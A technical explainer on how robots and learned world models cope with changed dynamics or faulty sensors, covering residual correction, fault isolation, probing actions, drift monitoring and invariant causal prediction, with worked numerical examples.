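The system can recognize only conditions it has learned. When Xing and colleagues cut one propeller, the drone's tracking error was initially 52 cm. New flight data and further training reduced it to 24 cm after two rounds and eventually to 12 cm. The approach also assumes that the hidden condition lasts long enough for the system to infer it. If the wind changed direction every tenth of a second, a 0.4-second history would mix several conditions.

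### Keeping the latent state and correcting its dynamics

Residual correction starts from a model of the original dynamics and learns only how the new dynamics differ. Suliga and colleagues use one version. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one, ReDRAW. It freezes the encoder and the original dynamics model, so the latent state keeps its meaning, and trains a small network δ to adjust the predictions.

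The latent state in ReDRAW consists of 256 variables with four possible values each. For every variable, the frozen model gives each value a score u, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. ReDRAW adds its correction to the scores first:

P(next latent state) = softmax(u + δ(z, a))

Suppose, for simplicity, that one variable has only two values, "box straight" and "box turned", and that the frozen model scores them 2 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If this push now usually turns the box in the robot's data, δ might learn to add −2 and +2, which changes the scores to 0 and 2 and swaps the probabilities.

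Training compares the corrected probabilities with those the frozen encoder computes from the next real observation. A new policy is then trained inside the corrected model. Because the latent states still mean the same thing, the old model's reward function still applies, so nobody has to score the robot's behaviour in the real world.

This reverses the remedy for a changed sensor, in which engineers keep the dynamics model and train a new encoder. Lanier and colleagues state that their method assumes only the transition dynamics differ and the encoder still works. To make this assumption hold in their robot experiment, they varied the simulated camera's position, tilt and field of view, and altered the colours and lighting of the training images.

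The robot was a small wheeled vehicle that had to follow a lane. A person drove it for about 17 minutes, or 10,000 steps, to collect the real data. The policy trained in simulation completed laps without the correction but strayed far from the centre of the lane, and the correction kept it close. When the effect of every command was then reversed, ReDRAW was the only one of the four methods tested to complete any laps.

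Reversed commands are a drastic change but a simple one, since the same rule applies everywhere. Lanier and colleagues suspect that a small dataset may be enough only for simple changes like this. In the simulated tests, 40,000 steps from an expert in the changed environment worked reliably, but data from random actions was only occasionally good enough, and the correction sometimes overfitted with only 10,000 expert steps. A designer whose robot has just stopped working may not have an expert for the new conditions.

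### Comparing the strategies

Dai and colleagues tested several strategies on the same two-legged robot. The table shows the percentage of simulated test segments completed with a 15 kg load and on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation over a narrow range | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| Randomisation over a wide range | 0 (crouched) | 0 (crouched) |
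| Estimation from recent history, as in RMA | 70.0 | 94.7 |
| Fitting the simulator's mass and friction to new data | 96.0 | 0 |
| Adapting a learned dynamics model to new data | 97.3 | 98.7 |

The history-based method was trained over the same wide range as the policy that crouched. Its better results suggest that the wide range hurt that policy mainly because the policy had to use one fixed way of walking across all of it. But the history-based method's success with the heavy load varied a lot between training seeds, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

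Fitting the simulator's parameters worked well for the load but failed completely on the slippery floor. There it estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89, which was too high, and a policy trained for that much grip slipped. Fitting to the recorded movements gave the wrong value even though the changed parameter was known.

Like residual correction, the best method in the table starts from a model learned in simulation and adjusts it with data from the changed world. The policy then trains inside the adjusted model. On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four trials with the load and five on the oiled surface.

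The adaptation used about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, collected with 20 different policies. Variety was important because a model trained on data from one good policy could be badly wrong about others. One such model predicted steady walking for a policy that fell over immediately in the simulator. In a separate test, collecting the same amount of data with 320 policies instead of one raised the final policy's normalised score from 0.15 to 0.90.

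Kumar and colleagues had designed RMA to avoid this kind of data collection. They argued that even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical to obtain, because a robot without a suitable policy would keep falling and damage itself. Dai and colleagues collected the data, but they name safer collection as their next task. The objection matters little for a robot pushing a box on a table, since a failed push usually breaks nothing.

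| Strategy | Data needed from the changed world | Range covered | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | The parameters and limits chosen in simulation | The policy has no way to adjust |
| Estimation from history | About half a second of normal operation | Conditions met in training, whether simulated or real | May still work, as with the 12 kg load, or may need new data, as with the cut propeller |
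| Residual correction | From 24 frames to tens of thousands of steps, followed by training | The changed condition that supplied the data | Can be worse than no correction, as with the ordinary box |

Because of these differences, the strategies suit different problems. A delivery robot that picks up a new load every few minutes can't stop to collect data for half an hour each time, so it needs randomisation or estimation from history. If a factory permanently switches to a heavier product, a correction learned once may be worth the effort, even if it makes the robot worse at handling the old product.

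Another drawback of methods that adapt while the robot works is that they may adapt when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues compared seven of them on a simulated arm, using their own versions of each. Under normal conditions, the unadapted policy succeeded in 95.0% of runs. Success fell to 90.0% with an RMA-style estimator and to 81.3% with GrBAL, which updates a learned dynamics model as the robot moves. But GrBAL was also the best of the seven under the physical changes, raising success from 33.0% to 52.3%.

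RoboAda reduces this problem by keeping "nothing has changed" as one of three hypotheses. The second is that the robot scales and shifts every command by fixed amounts, and the third is that the effect also depends on the robot's state, as when it picks up a load. After each chunk of actions, RoboAda uses a model of the original robot to infer which commands would have made that robot move as observed. Hypotheses that predicted those commands well gain weight. If the evidence clearly favours a gain of a and an offset of b, RoboAda replaces each planned command p with (p − b) / a. For example, a robot that moves half as far as it should receives commands twice as large.

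RoboAda achieved 69.6% success under the same physical changes and kept the original 95.0% without them. The competing hypotheses were particularly useful when Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the commands. With only the scale-and-shift hypothesis, success fell from 58.9% to 50.9%, because the method kept correcting for errors that would not recur. With all three hypotheses, success rose to 62.8%. RoboAda assumes that the policy's plan is still right and only its execution has gone wrong, so it can't help if a heavier object needs a different grasp. Zhang and colleagues have tested it only in simulation.

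All these estimates depend on accurate readings of how the robot moved. Xing and colleagues tracked their drone with an external motion-capture system, which is more precise than the cameras and motion sensors a drone would normally carry. They warn that with noisier readings, their model could fit sensor errors as if they were new dynamics, and the policy would then learn to compensate for a change that never happened.

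## Telling a changed sensor from a changed world

When a robot's readings stop matching its predictions, the cause may be a faulty sensor or a change in how things move. More data does not always show which. Suppose a cart is at distance x from a wall, a command u moves it by hu, and its sensor gives the reading y = gx. At design time, g and h are both 1.

x' = x + h × u

y = g × x

Multiplying the first line by g gives the rule for the readings:

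y' = y + g × h × u

The robot records its commands and readings but not x. That record determines the product g × h, but not g or h separately. Since the true starting distance is also unknown, any record that fits a sensor that reads 25% high (g = 1.25, h = 1) also fits an actuator that moves the cart 25% too far (g = 1, h = 1.25).

The difference matters when the task concerns x. A cart that has to stop at a reading of 1 m stops 1 m from the wall if the actuator is at fault, but 0.8 m away if the sensor is. Dividing every command by 1.25 makes the readings respond normally in both cases. It also restores the stability of the feedback loop, which depends only on g × h, but the cart with the bad sensor still stops at 0.8 m. The difference doesn't matter for some other tasks, such as returning to the place where the cart read 2 m an hour ago.

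Linear systems with many state variables have the same problem. As *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) explains, we can multiply the state by any invertible matrix and adjust the rest of the model to match without changing the relation between commands and readings. In the cart example, that matrix is the single number 1.25.

Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) prove a general test for differential equation models in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*. A combination of parameters is identifiable, at least among nearby values, if every change to the parameters and states that leaves the readings unchanged also leaves the combination unchanged. For the cart, doubling x and h while halving g doesn't affect any reading. This changes g and h but not their product.

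*Framing structural identifiability in terms of parameter symmetries* (2024) warns that checking only for rescaling can mislead. For example, the readings from the encoder that placed the cart 2 cm from its true position fitted the old dynamics because of a shift, not a rescaling.

### What breaks the tie

To separate the two explanations, an engineer needs a way to determine g or h independently. The simplest is a known distance. If the cart stands on a mark 2 m from the wall and the sensor reads 2.5 m, the sensor is wrong. One mark is enough to identify the error if it can only be one of scale, but the engineer needs a second mark if the sensor might instead be adding 50 cm to every reading.

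A trusted physical constant can also be used to tell a changed sensor from a changed world. A dropped ball falls about 1.23 m in half a second, so a sensor that measures 1.53 m is reading 25% high. This works because gravity is an invariant that nothing in a building can change.

The readings from the moment of the change can also help. If the sensor's scale changes while the cart stands 2 m from the wall, the reading jumps to 2.5 m without any command, whereas a change in the actuator causes no jump. But if the change happened overnight, the robot has no record of that moment.

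A second sensor helps if it is independent of the first. If their readings differ, at least one sensor is wrong. If both show the cart moving too far, the actuator is more likely the cause, unless someone calibrated both sensors against the same faulty ruler.

### Redundancy relations and residuals

Control engineers call this problem fault detection and isolation. Detection means noticing a fault, and isolation means locating it. According to *Generation of Analytical Redundancy Relations for FDI purposes*, all such methods rely on redundancy, relations that should hold among the measured quantities. A relation's residual is the amount by which it fails to hold. If nothing is wrong, the residual is zero apart from noise.

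A cart with two sensors has three useful residuals:

| Residual | First sensor reads high | Second sensor reads high | Cart moves too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁' − y₁ − u | Not zero | Zero | Not zero |
| y₂' − y₂ − u | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |
| y₁ − y₂ | Not zero | Not zero | Zero |

Each column has a different pattern, so the residuals identify the fault as long as there is only one.

Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, works through the example of an electric motor with sensors for its angle and its speed. With readings 0.4 seconds apart, two of its residuals are approximately

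r₁ = new angle − old angle − 0.33 × old speed − 0.07 × voltage

r₂ = new speed − 0.67 × old speed − 0.33 × voltage

If the motor always receives one unit more voltage than the controller commands, the residuals are (0.07, 0.33). If the speed sensor always reads one unit too high, they are (−0.33, 0.33). A larger fault scales both residuals by the same factor, so their ratio shows which fault occurred.

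Without the angle sensor, only r₂ is available, and both faults give it the same value of 0.33. The angle sensor separates them because extra voltage turns the motor faster, while a bad speed sensor does not.

Noise makes the directions less clear. Gustafsson first rescales the residuals so that noise has the same size in every direction. If the rescaled residuals are too large to be noise, the program chooses the fault whose direction is closest. For the motor, it chooses correctly 99.5% of the time, or 95% when the speed sensor has ten times the noise variance. A longer stretch of readings makes mistakes rarer but delays detection.

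A model of an F-16's vertical motion is a more complicated example, with three actuator faults and three sensor faults. A fault in the forward-acceleration actuator and an offset in the forward-speed sensor push the residuals in nearly the same direction, and the program mistakes one for the other about 40% of the time. An offset in the altitude sensor leaves every residual at zero. Nothing else in the model measures absolute height, so the program can't distinguish this offset from the aircraft flying at a different height.

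Gustafsson also derives residuals from recorded data without a model of the system, and these perform only slightly worse than model-based residuals. But like a learned world model, they can cause a false alarm when the system enters conditions missing from the data.

### Several faults at once

Single faults can be told apart if each shifts the residuals in a different direction, but telling combinations apart requires a stricter condition. Suppose three faults shift a pair of residuals by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each is easy to recognise alone, but the first two together produce the same shift as the third.

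*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for small faults, using the readings and their rates of change. A fault can be isolated only if no combination of the other faults produces the same effect. A fault's effect depends on the system's current state, so it may be possible to isolate the fault at one moment but not at another. The rule compares faults only with one another, so an unknown starting state can still look like a fault, as the F-16's altitude does.

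Whether a fault can be detected also depends on the command. Taheri and colleagues test their method on a simulated spacecraft that turns using four spinning wheels. When a wheel loses half its effectiveness, the missing torque is half of what the controller commands. If the controller commands no torque, the fault has no effect and leaves no evidence.

Another approach builds a separate detector for each fault and designs it to ignore all the others. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) points out that a detector designed to ignore a sensor fault must not use that sensor at all. A test for changed friction that has to work even with a faulty camera therefore needs some other way to measure how the box moved.

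### Moving before the task

An engineer can choose movements that make the faults easier to separate. System identification, which estimates a system's parameters from its inputs and outputs, often uses inputs designed for this purpose. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to current robot policies with a method called PEA (Probe, Estimate, Act).

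Some deployment shifts are visual, such as a moved camera, and others affect actuation, such as a retuned controller, a delay or an added load. A moved camera changes the first image the policy receives, but an actuation shift has no effect until the robot moves, so the policy chooses its first chunk of actions without any evidence of it.

In simulation, Cosmos-Policy normally succeeded in 98% of runs on one group of tasks. Its success rate fell to 15% when Liu and colleagues tripled the stiffness of the arm's controller, which made each command move the arm too far. It fell to 9% when a force of 30 N pulled the gripper down.

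With PEA, the arm makes 30 small steps in free space before each task. It waits for two steps, then moves along or around each of its six axes in turn, with two pushes one way and two equal pushes back. In the last four steps, it closes and opens the empty gripper. PEA assumes that each axis follows a simple rule:

movement at step t = k × h × (command at step t − d) + b

Here k is the normal movement for one unit of command, h is the gain, d is a delay of up to three steps and b is a constant drift caused by an outside force. The probe has to reveal h, d and b.

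### Why the pushes add up to zero

Suppose each push normally moves the arm 6 mm. The arm now has a gain of 1.5, a delay of one step and a drift of −1 mm per step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal movement (mm) | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed movement (mm) | −1 | 8 | 8 | −10 | −10 | −1 | −1 |

The drift is the easiest to find because the forward and backward pushes cancel over the whole probe, whatever the gain and delay. Any remaining displacement comes from the drift, which here moves the arm −30 mm in 30 steps, or −1 mm per step.

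To find the gain and delay, the program shifts the normal pattern by zero, one, two and three steps. For each shift, it multiplies the shifted pattern by the observed movement at each step, adds the products and divides the total by 144, the pattern's sum of squares. The results are 0.375, 1.5, 0.375 and −0.75. The match is strongest at a shift of one step, which correctly gives a delay of one step and a gain of 1.5.

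The drift does not affect these answers, because its contribution is −1 × (6 + 6 − 6 − 6) = 0. If all four pushes had gone forwards, the arm would have moved 8 mm per push instead of 9 mm, and the drift would have looked like a lower gain.

Moving one axis at a time also matters because the simulated controller does not follow the rule exactly. Doubling a command roughly doubles a straight movement but increases a rotation by only 27% to 70%. When only one axis moves, a separate correction for each axis can account for this. The probe that moved one axis at a time had an average error of 1.8% in the estimated gain, compared with 12.9% to 14.8% for three probes of the same length that moved several axes at once.

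After the probe, PEA divides each command by the estimated gain and adds a correction for the drift. If there is a delay, the arm also pauses after each chunk of actions so the next image shows the finished movement.

### What the probe can and can't correct

Liu and colleagues tested six changes not in the training data: a softer or stiffer controller, a downward force of 15 or 30 N, and a delay of one or two steps. The table gives Cosmos-Policy's average success over all six.

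| What the program estimates | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% |
| Gain | 38.0% |
| Gain and delay | 78.0% |
| Gain, delay and drift | 89.7% |

Estimating only the gain was worse than making no correction. With a two-step delay, the response to the forward pushes arrives during the backward pushes, so the gain can appear negative, and the program then reverses the policy's commands. Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 98% and 92% of runs with the delays when no correction was applied, but never with the gain-only correction.

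The full estimate raised success from 15% to 96% with the stiffer controller and from 9% to 65% under the 30 N force. The same estimator also raised the average success of a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, from 63.5% to 89.0%. On another group of tasks with the softer controller, however, the correction lowered Cosmos-Policy's success from 79% to 62%.

Four further changes did not fit PEA's rule. This comparison includes an extra set of trained weights that PEA uses to handle moved cameras.

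| Change | Original policy | With PEA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal commands rotated by 30° | 27% | 14% |
| Half of each command one step late, the other half two | 91% | 88% |
| Every command loses a fixed amount of its strength | 59% | 79% |
| Downward force grows from 0 to 30 N during the task | 96% | 96% |

PEA fits each of these with the nearest change its rule can describe. It treats the lost strength as a gain of about 0.7, which is close enough to help. The rotated commands are a worse fit, because a push along one horizontal axis also moves the arm along the other. The probe records this sideways movement, but the estimator uses only the movement along the pushed axis. A residual for the other axes could reveal the problem before PEA makes a harmful correction. Liu and colleagues suggest such a check as future work.

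The probe also takes place in free space with an empty gripper, so it can't measure the mass of a box or the friction under it. The arm needs room for the probe, since it moved about 11 cm from its starting point under the 30 N force. The main tests undid this movement by resetting the simulator after each probe. In a separate test, the arm returned to within 2 mm of its starting point in at most 25 steps and moved no objects.

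Moving the camera doesn't affect the estimate, because PEA measures the arm's movement without using the images. In six tests that combined changes in gains, gripper strength and camera angle, the estimator raised success from 42.8% to 76.3%. Adding the weights for moved cameras raised it to 93.0%.

This separation works only if the arm's measurement of its own movement is accurate, as it was in the simulator. If the joint sensors overstated every movement by 25%, the probe would measure a gain of 1.25, and PEA would make an accurate arm move too little. The probe has the same g × h ambiguity as the cart.

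The evidence from real hardware is still limited. With a 200-gram weight on a real robot arm, a policy succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without PEA and 8 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A belief about the state and the change

PEA makes one estimate and then treats it as exact. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a way to consider several explanations at once. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard framework for planning when readings don't fully reveal the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan divide the state into variables, each with its own causal rule, and treat a shift σ as a change to one or more of those rules. They include each sensor reading among the variables, so σ can represent a faulty sensor as well as a slippery floor.

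The robot keeps a probability for every combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each action and reading:

new belief in (s', σ) ∝ P(o | s') × Σ P(s' | s, a, σ) × old belief in (s, σ)

This is the belief update from the first section, with σ added.

Suppose the robot in the row of four squares considers two floors equally likely: the normal one, where 90% of moves go the intended way, and the slippery one, where 50% do. The robot makes its first move east and finds no goal. This result has a probability of two thirds on either floor, so the robot has learned nothing about the floor.

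The robot then moves east again. Its chance of finding another blank square is 55% on the normal floor and 75% on the slippery one. If it finds one, the probability that the floor is slippery rises from 50% to 58%. If it finds the goal instead, that probability falls to 36%.

A planner can take these possible discoveries into account when it chooses an action. For any fixed plan, the expected score is an average over the combinations of state and shift, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable score is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that this holds for any finite number of steps, even when the shift is unknown. Standard planning algorithms rely on this property, so they still work, although a belief over both state and shift takes more computation. The paper reports no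 experiments.

The method can't separate explanations that always predict the same readings. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 80% to a bad sensor and 20% to a bad actuator, and either fault would produce the same g × h. Those probabilities won't change however far the cart drives. But if the planner's model includes a known mark, the planner can calculate that visiting it would show which one is faulty.

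Even when we know which variable changed, we may not know how it changed. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. This could happen because the new process leaves every head alone and turns half of the tails into heads, or because it turns every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails. On a coin that normally lands heads 90% of the time, the first process would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

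### Watching for drift

Both PEA and the joint belief need a description of the possible changes in advance. A simpler monitoring method only compares recent behaviour with past behaviour. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) represent each run as a sequence of visited states and count the edits needed to turn one sequence into another.

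A robot that usually visits squares A, B, C, D and E might now visit A, B, B, C and D. Inserting a second B and deleting the E turns the first sequence into the second, so the edit distance between them is two. If recent runs are much farther from the normal runs than the normal runs are from each other, the dynamics may have changed. The method requires neither a score nor a model of the environment. In tests with artificial changes, it distinguished altered from unaltered conditions at various noise levels. Random movement makes changes harder to detect, because a robot on an unchanged floor may also slip at B.

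*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the world model's prediction error at each step with a recent average and adds up the excess. A single bad prediction has little effect, but a series of them triggers an alarm. The robot then discards old training data to learn the new dynamics faster. The tests used sudden changes in gravity and actuator wear.

Because the average moves with recent errors, the monitor is designed to respond only to abrupt changes. It could miss a gripper wearing down over a year.

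These monitors can detect a change without identifying its cause. A moved camera can raise a world model's prediction error as much as a heavier box does. Moving the camera can also alter the sequence of visited states if the robot works out its position from images. If the robot responded to the moved camera by discarding its old data, it would lose correct information about how boxes slide.

Passive monitoring can also miss a fault. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes that do not affect a robot's behaviour under its current policy. For example, a robot that always turns left will behave normally even if its right turn is faulty, until a new task requires it to turn right. Only a deliberate test, such as making the robot turn right, would reveal the fault before then.

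### When the sensor and the dynamics change together

If both g and h change, the two changes can hide each other. Suppose the cart's sensor reads 25% high while worn wheels move the cart only 80% as far as they should. Then

g × h = 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

Every command now changes the reading by exactly the expected amount, but the cart still stops 0.8 m from the wall instead of 1 m. A world model trained on the readings remains accurate, a residual computed from commands and readings stays at zero, and a probe that relies on this sensor measures a normal gain.

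Wibowo and colleagues show that changes like these can't cancel in a complete record that includes the true states, and can appear to cancel only when part of the interaction is hidden. An external camera system that measured the cart's true position would therefore reveal both faults at once, but robots in ordinary use rarely have one.

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem if any of them may have changed. Two sensors give two products, g₁ × h and g₂ × h, but there are three unknowns, and each additional sensor adds one product and one unknown. The engineer can compare the sensors with each other, but can't determine the true scale without a trusted sensor, a mark or a physical constant to check them against.

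An engineer who has none of these can still choose a command that is safe under every explanation. If the sensor might read up to 25% high and the cart must stay at least 1 m from the wall, it can stop at a reading of 1.25 m. If the sensor is accurate, the cart will be 25 cm farther away than necessary.

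## Learning what stays fixed from several environments

Here, an environment is one set of conditions under which someone collected data, such as a site, a month or a camera position. A designer with data from several environments can look for relations that held in all of them. Data from a single environment isn't enough, because an accidental relation can hold there as reliably as a physical law.

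### Floor colour or traction

Suppose a warehouse robot has to predict whether its wheels will slip on the next stretch of floor. It can use the floor's colour, since dark floors have tended to be slippery, or a traction reading from a small test wheel. The table shows how often each cue predicts correctly.

| Predictor | Site A | Site B | Both sites, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 90% | 70% | 80% |
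| Traction reading | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An engineer with data only from site A would choose colour. In the pooled data, colour and traction are equally accurate. Traction looks better only when the sites are compared, because its accuracy stayed the same while colour's fell by 20 points. At site C, the dark floors are rubber mats that grip well, and colour is right only 20% of the time.

Giving a learning program both readings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the wheels slip half the time and the two readings make their errors independently. In the pooled data, when both readings point to a slip, a slip follows 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is right half the time. The best pooled rule predicts with high confidence when the readings agree and picks at random when they disagree. At site C, that rule is right only half the time, even if traction alone is still right 80% of the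 time.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers often shuffle together data from different sources before training, which prevents them from comparing the sources. Splitting the shuffled data doesn't help, because two random halves follow the same distribution.

### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the comparison into an algorithm that looks for the direct causes of a target such as wheel slip.

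1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target has the same conditional distribution, given those predictors, in every environment. Reject the set if the distributions clearly differ.
3. Return only the predictors that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose 70% of traction readings are low at site A and 30% are low at site B, and a low reading means an 80% chance of slipping at both sites. The table gives the chance of a slip when every predictor in the set indicates a slip.

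| Set of predictors | Site A | Site B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% | Rejected |
| Colour | 94% | 59% | Rejected |
| Traction | 80% | 80% | Kept |
| Colour and traction | 97% | 90% | Rejected |

Only one set remains, so the algorithm returns traction. But if low readings are equally common at both sites, the wheels slip half the time at each, and the empty set also passes. The two remaining sets have no member in common, so the algorithm returns nothing. This is correct because traction and slipping now have the same joint distribution at both sites, so comparing the sites can't show whether low traction causes slips or a slipping wheel causes low readings.

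The algorithm can also return nothing if two sensors are near-duplicates, because a set may pass with either one alone. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set always passes and the algorithm returns nothing. Small samples have a similar effect, because weak tests reject few sets.

This caution limits how often the method names a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the final answer can't include a false cause, so the chance of naming one is at most 5%, however similar the environments are.

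The guarantee requires the measured variables to include the target's direct causes. Random variation in the target must be independent of those causes and have the same distribution at every site. The main version also assumes that relations are linear and that no hidden variable influences the target. The engineer doesn't need to know what differed between the sites, but the rule that produces the target from its causes must have been the same at all of them.

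When the target is a robot's next state, that last condition is the assumption of stable dynamics. The method can find which variables the dynamics depend on, but it assumes the dynamics are the same at every site. If someone hid weights in the boxes at site B, the true causes could fail the test and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Engineers who have only one large dataset can sometimes divide it into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the data is divided by something that isn't an effect of the target, such as the date. Dividing it into late and punctual deliveries would be a mistake, because slips cause delays and the late runs would therefore contain more slips at every traction reading.

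The number of sets is another limit, since twenty candidate predictors already give more than a million. A camera image has thousands of pixels, none of which itself causes slipping.

### Learning the predictors too

Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the predictors from raw data. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a rule w that makes a prediction from those features:

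minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments e, subject to w being the best possible rule for Φ in every one of them

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. If Φ includes floor colour, the best rule gives colour more weight at site A than at site B, so no single rule is best at both. If Φ includes only traction, the same rule is best at both sites. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the method allows the amount of random variation to differ between environments.

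The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate optimisation for each environment. The practical version therefore checks only whether multiplying every prediction by some number would reduce the error:

minimise Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here w is a single number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the predictions are already at the best scale in every environment, the penalty is zero.

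Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour did so 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem to two yes-or-no inputs and calculated the exact solutions. Ordinary training on pooled data relied on colour and was wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. Both the full method and the single-multiplier version relied on shape.

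In the next experiment, shape was the stronger signal. It was right 90% of the time, while colour was right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. This should have been easier, but the single-multiplier version now relied on colour more than pooled training did. When colour was right only 10% of the time, the error was 0.38 for the single-multiplier version, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for the full method.

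The penalty misses the faulty predictor because it only checks whether rescaling all the predictions would improve them. The predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel, so no overall rescaling would help and the penalty is zero. More training environments don't help if colour is right more than 72% of the time in all of them. In experiments with neural networks, the practical method did about as well as pooled training on this problem, so the failure was milder than expected from the calculation.

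Sampling error causes a further problem, since two finite datasets almost never match exactly. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three training environments by at most half a percentage point. With the constraint enforced exactly, the single-multiplier version ignored both inputs and always predicted zero.

### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that in the linear case, if d features have a relationship with the target that varies between environments, invariant risk minimization needs more than d training environments to be sure of discarding them all. This result assumes unlimited data from each environment.

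To see why, suppose the robot also records an echo from the floor. Colour and echo have the average scores below on slippery floors and the opposite scores on other floors. The noise is the same at every site.

| Site | Colour | Echo | Colour + echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each feature varies between A and B, but their sum is the same at both. A program trained on those two sites could treat the sum as invariant, and it would be wrong at C. If C were also a training site, the only weighting of the two features that would give the same value at all three would be the one that ignores both. Each new environment normally rules out one such combination, so twenty features of this kind would require at least 21 environments.

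With too few environments, the method selects the misleading combination, because it carries extra information about the training sites and so lowers the training error. Images are likely to have far more varying features than anyone has sites. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but those environments differed in simpler or more deliberate ways than two real warehouses would.

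The nonlinear result is less encouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and every feature on other inputs. It looks almost perfect in training, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data, and if the misleading relations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong nearly every time. A good training result therefore can't rule out such a predictor, though the construction doesn't establish how often real training would produce one.

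### Different observations over the same dynamics

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to the case where the sensors change but the world does not. A block MDP is a decision problem with hidden states in which every observation identifies the state that produced it. Zhang and colleagues consider a family of these problems that share their states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how states appear, for example because a sensor has moved or the lighting has changed.

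Their first method applies invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target, then repeats it with each variable it finds as the new target. Repeating it matters because a variable can affect later rewards without affecting the current one. When a cart balances a pole, the current reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

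For images, they train a network with two latent states. One has dynamics that all the environments share, and the other holds what is specific to each one. A decoder reconstructs the next image from both. They train the encoder with an adversarial loss, like the one Wang and colleagues used, so that a classifier can't identify the environment from the shared state.

In a simulated running task, training with two background colours gave better predictions on new backgrounds than training with one, pooling the data or using invariant risk minimisation. In another test, a policy was trained on two camera angles and tested on a third. Its error on the new angle still grew during training, though more slowly than with the alternatives.

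The classifier can make the encoder discard too much. If boxes usually start on the left at site A and on the right at site B, a box's position helps identify the site, so training pushes the encoder to discard that position. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned against making features follow the same distribution everywhere, because a true cause can be more common in one place than another.

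Even a good representation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions at a new site. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that the average error there is at most

δ + 2 × L × W

δ limits the model's error in training, L measures how quickly the dynamics vary from one latent state to another, and W is the distance between the old and new distributions of latent states. W is large when the robot spends its time in unfamiliar states, and the bound applies only if the dynamics are shared.

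### When the operator knows more than the robot

Comparing sites can also fail because of how people chose the actions in the data. Suppose half of the floors are wet, the robot can't detect water, and a human operator who sees it usually slows down. The chance of a slip is:

| Floor | Driving slowly | Driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 40% | 80% |
| Dry | 5% | 10% |

The operator drives slowly on 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. In the recorded data, slips therefore follow 36.5% of slow drives and 17% of fast ones. A planner that relied on those figures would speed up to avoid slipping. But if it chose its speed regardless of whether the floor was wet, it would slip in 22.5% of slow drives and 45% of fast ones.

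Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this error. They study software agents, such as one that coordinates payments and shipping, but the argument applies to any hidden cause that affects both the action and its result. Adding more sites doesn't help either if operators everywhere slow down for water, because the misleading relation would be the same at every site and would pass a test for invariance.

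The remedy is to vary the actions for reasons unrelated to the water. In general, according to Kori and Russo's *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), a prediction given an action is also a prediction of the action's effect if the actions were chosen at random, or if nothing unmeasured influenced both action and outcome once the state is known. The data must also include each action in each relevant state.

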